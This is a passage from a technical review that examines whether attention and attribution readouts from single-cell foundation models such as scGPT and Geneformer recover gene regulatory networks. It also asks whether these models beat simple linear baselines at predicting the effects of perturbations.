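These results are evidence against weight products more than against gradients. In a linear network the two are the same, because the gradient of the forecast $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}x$ is $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. The linear network's success therefore agrees with the theorem of Wang and colleagues. In Mamba or a transformer, the product leaves out everything between the first and last layers. The comparison of architectures included a transformer but used the weight product to read out its graph, so the gradient readout is still untested here. Wang and colleagues also trained on much longer series. The same controls apply to a graph read from gradients,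 which also has to beat tuned regression on an equal amount of data.

### Attention in models of gene expression

Gene regulation provides a test with real interventions. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and biologists call the map of these links a gene regulatory network. Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of millions of cells. With CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, researchers can turn one gene up or down and see which other genes change in activity.

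scGPT and Geneformer are transformers pretrained on millions of such cells, and their developers present attention as a source of gene networks. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, ran 37 analyses of this idea. They address two separate questions: whether attention finds links that biologists have already catalogued, and whether it predicts which genes change when someone turns another gene down.

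The baselines for the second question were properties of single genes, such as how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The table gives AUROC for two human cell lines.

| Predictor of which genes change | K562 (leukaemia) | RPE1 (retina) |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.88 | 0.87 |
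| Three single-gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Individually, the three properties scored 0.81 to 0.88 in K562. A gene's variance in untreated cells is the same whichever other gene the experimenters turned down, so it works like the popular targets in the example above. Some genes respond detectably to almost anything. In RPE1, attention beat correlation, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for single-gene properties. In experiments that turned genes up, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

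An earlier version, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, concluded more strongly in its title that attention tracks genes that rise and fall together and holds no regulatory signal of its own. The evidence for this is mixed. In K562, attention scored 0.66 on the catalogued links, against 0.63 for rewired graphs, and adjusting for properties of the individual genes removed about three quarters of its above-chance signal. But a layer-by-layer analysis of Geneformer found a score of 0.75 in one late layer, and adjusting for the correlation between genes left 97% of the signal. So attention seems to overlap more with single-gene properties than with co-expression.

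The published version therefore says that attention does contain some regulatory information. Computing attention scores within groups of similar cells and then combining the scores improved recovery of catalogued links by up to 1.85 times. Kendiukhov explains that the two questions can have different answers because a real link may produce little change if other genes compensate.

Kendiukhov also removed the 50 of Geneformer's 324 attention heads that best matched catalogued links. The score for predicting experimental results fell from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This suggests that regulatory information is spread across the network.

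A simpler explanation may be that the readout came from attention in layer 13 of 18, which changes to later layers could not have affected. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score reported for that layer, and disabling all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward part of layer 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. This could also explain why removing randomly chosen heads did more damage, since some of those come from early layers, while heads that match regulatory links are concentrated in late ones.

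The test on scGPT avoids some of this problem by measuring how well the whole model's attention recovers catalogued links. Removing the 20 best-matching heads lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the tissue, which is about as much as removing 20 random heads did.

A negative result also needs evidence that the test could have come out positive. Kendiukhov simulated 300 genes with planted links. In this simulation, pairwise scores raised AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, while shuffled labels produced almost no gain. But the simulation gave all genes equal variance, which removed the strongest competing predictor. It therefore doesn't show that the test would detect a weak pairwise signal on top of a strong variance effect, which is the situation in real cells.

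### A simulated cell with a known network

Because catalogues of gene regulation are incomplete, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, 2026) simulated cells with 128 genes, each with 10 randomly chosen regulators. They pretrained scGPT from scratch on 8 million undisturbed cells. They then added STATE, a network that predicts the effects of perturbations, and trained the combination on another 5 million undisturbed cells and about a million in which one gene's expression had been raised or lowered.

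The simulation distinguishes direct from total effects. If gene activity $x$ changes at the rate $Ax+b+\gamma$, where $A$ is the regulatory network and $\gamma$ the push from outside, then

$$\text{direct effect}=A\gamma,\qquad \text{total effect}=-A^{-1}\gamma.$$

Suppose gene 1 drives gene 2 and gene 2 drives gene 3, both with strength 2, and each gene's activity decays at rate 1. A push of 1 on gene 1 eventually raises gene 2 by 2 and gene 3 by 4. Gene 3 changes most, even though gene 1 does not drive it directly.

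Rezaei Jafari and colleagues read out links with layer-wise relevance propagation, from the same family of methods that Wang and colleagues used on forecasters. Tracing predictions back to the activity of individual genes recovered direct links modestly but better than chance. The true network matched the readout better than all 999 rewired networks did ($p=0.001$). This method did not recover the links' signs or the total effects. Tracing predictions back to the input that names the perturbed gene worked better, but only about as well as looking at which genes the model predicted would change. The measured changes in the perturbed cells, used directly, matched the true regulation much better than any readout from the model.

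They compared the readouts with those from networks with entirely random weights and from a pretrained scGPT joined to an untrained STATE. After five rounds of training, attributions recovered more known links than these controls, but the model's predicted changes did not yet. Recovery kept improving with further training, so learning produced at least part of the match with known links.

Another test shows how a plausible control can mislead. Researchers usually know only a few links, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues revealed only which of the six most responsive genes were direct targets of each perturbed gene. The readouts easily beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled perturbations but did not significantly beat rewired networks, so they had identified responsive genes without distinguishing direct targets from the rest.

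The model was also a mediocre predictor. It identified perturbations well, but its average error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for always predicting the average perturbed cell. This makes its weak recovery of the network less surprising, and a better predictor might recover more of it.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues separately tested whether readouts describe the trained model correctly, by removing genes from the input in order of their scores and measuring the effect on the model's classification of cell types. For scGPT, relevance propagation scored 5.1, attention 0.9, gradients multiplied by inputs 0.3, and random scores about 0. This supports Wang and colleagues' choice of readout, but the test measures what the model uses, which can include a confounded relation.

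### Asking the model better questions

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, argue that these models hold transferable regulatory knowledge but the usual readouts are too crude to extract it. One common method sets a gene's activity to zero and records how the predictions for other genes change. This is a larger change for a very active gene than for a quiet one, so the results are not comparable across genes.

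Their alternative starts with an imaginary cell in which every gene has the same activity. They set one gene's activity to a series of values and, at each value, record either the change in the model's prediction for another gene or the gradient of that prediction. A small network, the translator, turns this profile into a probability that the two genes are linked. They train the translator on known links in one dataset and test it on others, while scGPT or a similar model, scBenchmark, stays frozen.

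The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Half the test pairs were real links, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The columns labelled "experiments" use a mouse stem cell network derived from disabling or boosting genes.

| Readout | scGPT: average | scGPT: experiments | scBenchmark: average | scBenchmark: experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a gene to zero | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
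| Attention | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Translator on gene embeddings | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Translator on gradients | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Translator on changes and gradients | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The average improvement is large and persisted when real links were rarer. With ten non-links for every link, the combined method scored 0.41 on scBenchmark, where guessing would score 0.09. The frozen models evidently contain information that attention does not capture.

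It is less clear that the information is causal. The biggest gains came on links from STRING, a database of associations between proteins, where some scores exceeded 0.9. On the one network based on interventions, the new methods did no better than the old ones, although a single dataset can't settle this. The translator is also trained on labelled links, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learned there, such as what kinds of genes tend to be regulators. The main comparisons are between readouts of trained models. Running the same translator on an untrained model would show how much of the 0.74 comes from pretraining, and testing it against rewired networks would show how much depends on specific links.

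### Predicting the results of experiments

One can also test, without extracting a graph, whether pretraining helps a model predict the effects of interventions. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple baselines.

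In the first test, the models learned from experiments that activated 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the results for 62 new pairs. A simple baseline added the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating one gene raises a third gene's log activity by 1.0 and activating another raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline. The baseline can't predict interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum of its single effects, but the deep models detected these no better than a rule that always predicts no change.

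In the second test, the models predicted the effect of turning down a gene that they had never seen perturbed. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average response to all the perturbations in training. A linear model that used gene representations from scGPT or scFoundation predicted as well as or better than scGPT itself, but it did not consistently beat a linear model that used representations computed directly from the training experiments.

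The best predictor was a linear model that used representations from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on interventions helped consistently, but atlases of undisturbed cells added only a little, which fits the argument from Pearl's hierarchy.

Later papers disagree about how to measure the accuracy of these predictions. *Systema* found that simple averages matched established methods on ten datasets. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* replies that such findings largely come from badly chosen metrics. After several benchmarks on each side, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". The choice of metric matters because most genes barely change in any one experiment. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell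 and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), all the models approximated a cell's overall activity after a perturbation, but predicting the response itself was much harder. On one dataset, the best predictions for the genes that responded came from gene representations derived from language. This fits Zečević and colleagues' point that text can state causal facts directly.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, suggest why linear models perform so well. They examined the STATE decoder with three pretrained encoders. Its first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every cell, and the useful part of that vector lies in 4 to 32 directions fixed by the training perturbations. A new perturbation is easy to predict if its effect resembles one from training. With the strongest encoder, the correlation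 between predicted and observed changes averaged 0.44 over all new perturbations but 0.14 over those unlike anything in training. A linear model with the same inputs scored 0.40 and 0.16. The accuracy of a model that had learned a general rule of regulation should not depend so heavily on whether the training data included a similar effect.

Linear methods have also continued to improve. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) represents each perturbation as a short list of numbers that is the same in every cell line, and each cell line as a matrix that turns those numbers into changes in gene activity. After the matrix for a new cell line was fitted to some of the experiments in that line, the model predicted the rest more accurately than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

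### Masked training and the missing order

scGPT and Geneformer use masked training: they hide part of a cell's gene activity and predict it from the rest. (Kendiukhov's earlier version calls scGPT autoregressive, but Qi and colleagues and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues both describe masked training.) The difference matters for a graph, because a masked model can predict a gene from its effects as well as from its causes.

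Suppose genes A and B are unrelated, each with variance 1, and both raise gene C:

$$C = A + B + N,$$

where the noise $N$ also has variance 1. If A is hidden, the best prediction from the other two is $(C-B)/2$. The squared gradient is 0.25 for C, which is an effect of A, and 0.25 for B, which has no connection with A except through C. Nothing is hidden from the data here, and the predictor is perfect. A forecaster that sees only the past avoids this error, provided that every cause acts before its effect.

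Next-token training would not fix the problem for cells, because a cell's measurements are all taken at one moment. Cell2Sentence, a family of next-token models, lists genes from most to least active, so a regulator can come after its target. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used these models to classify cells and found that attributions favoured known marker genes, but they did not test the models for regulation.

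So the single-cell results are weak evidence about forecasters trained on long time series, where the order of the data helps identify causes. They are more relevant to language models, because prose can also mention an effect before its cause.
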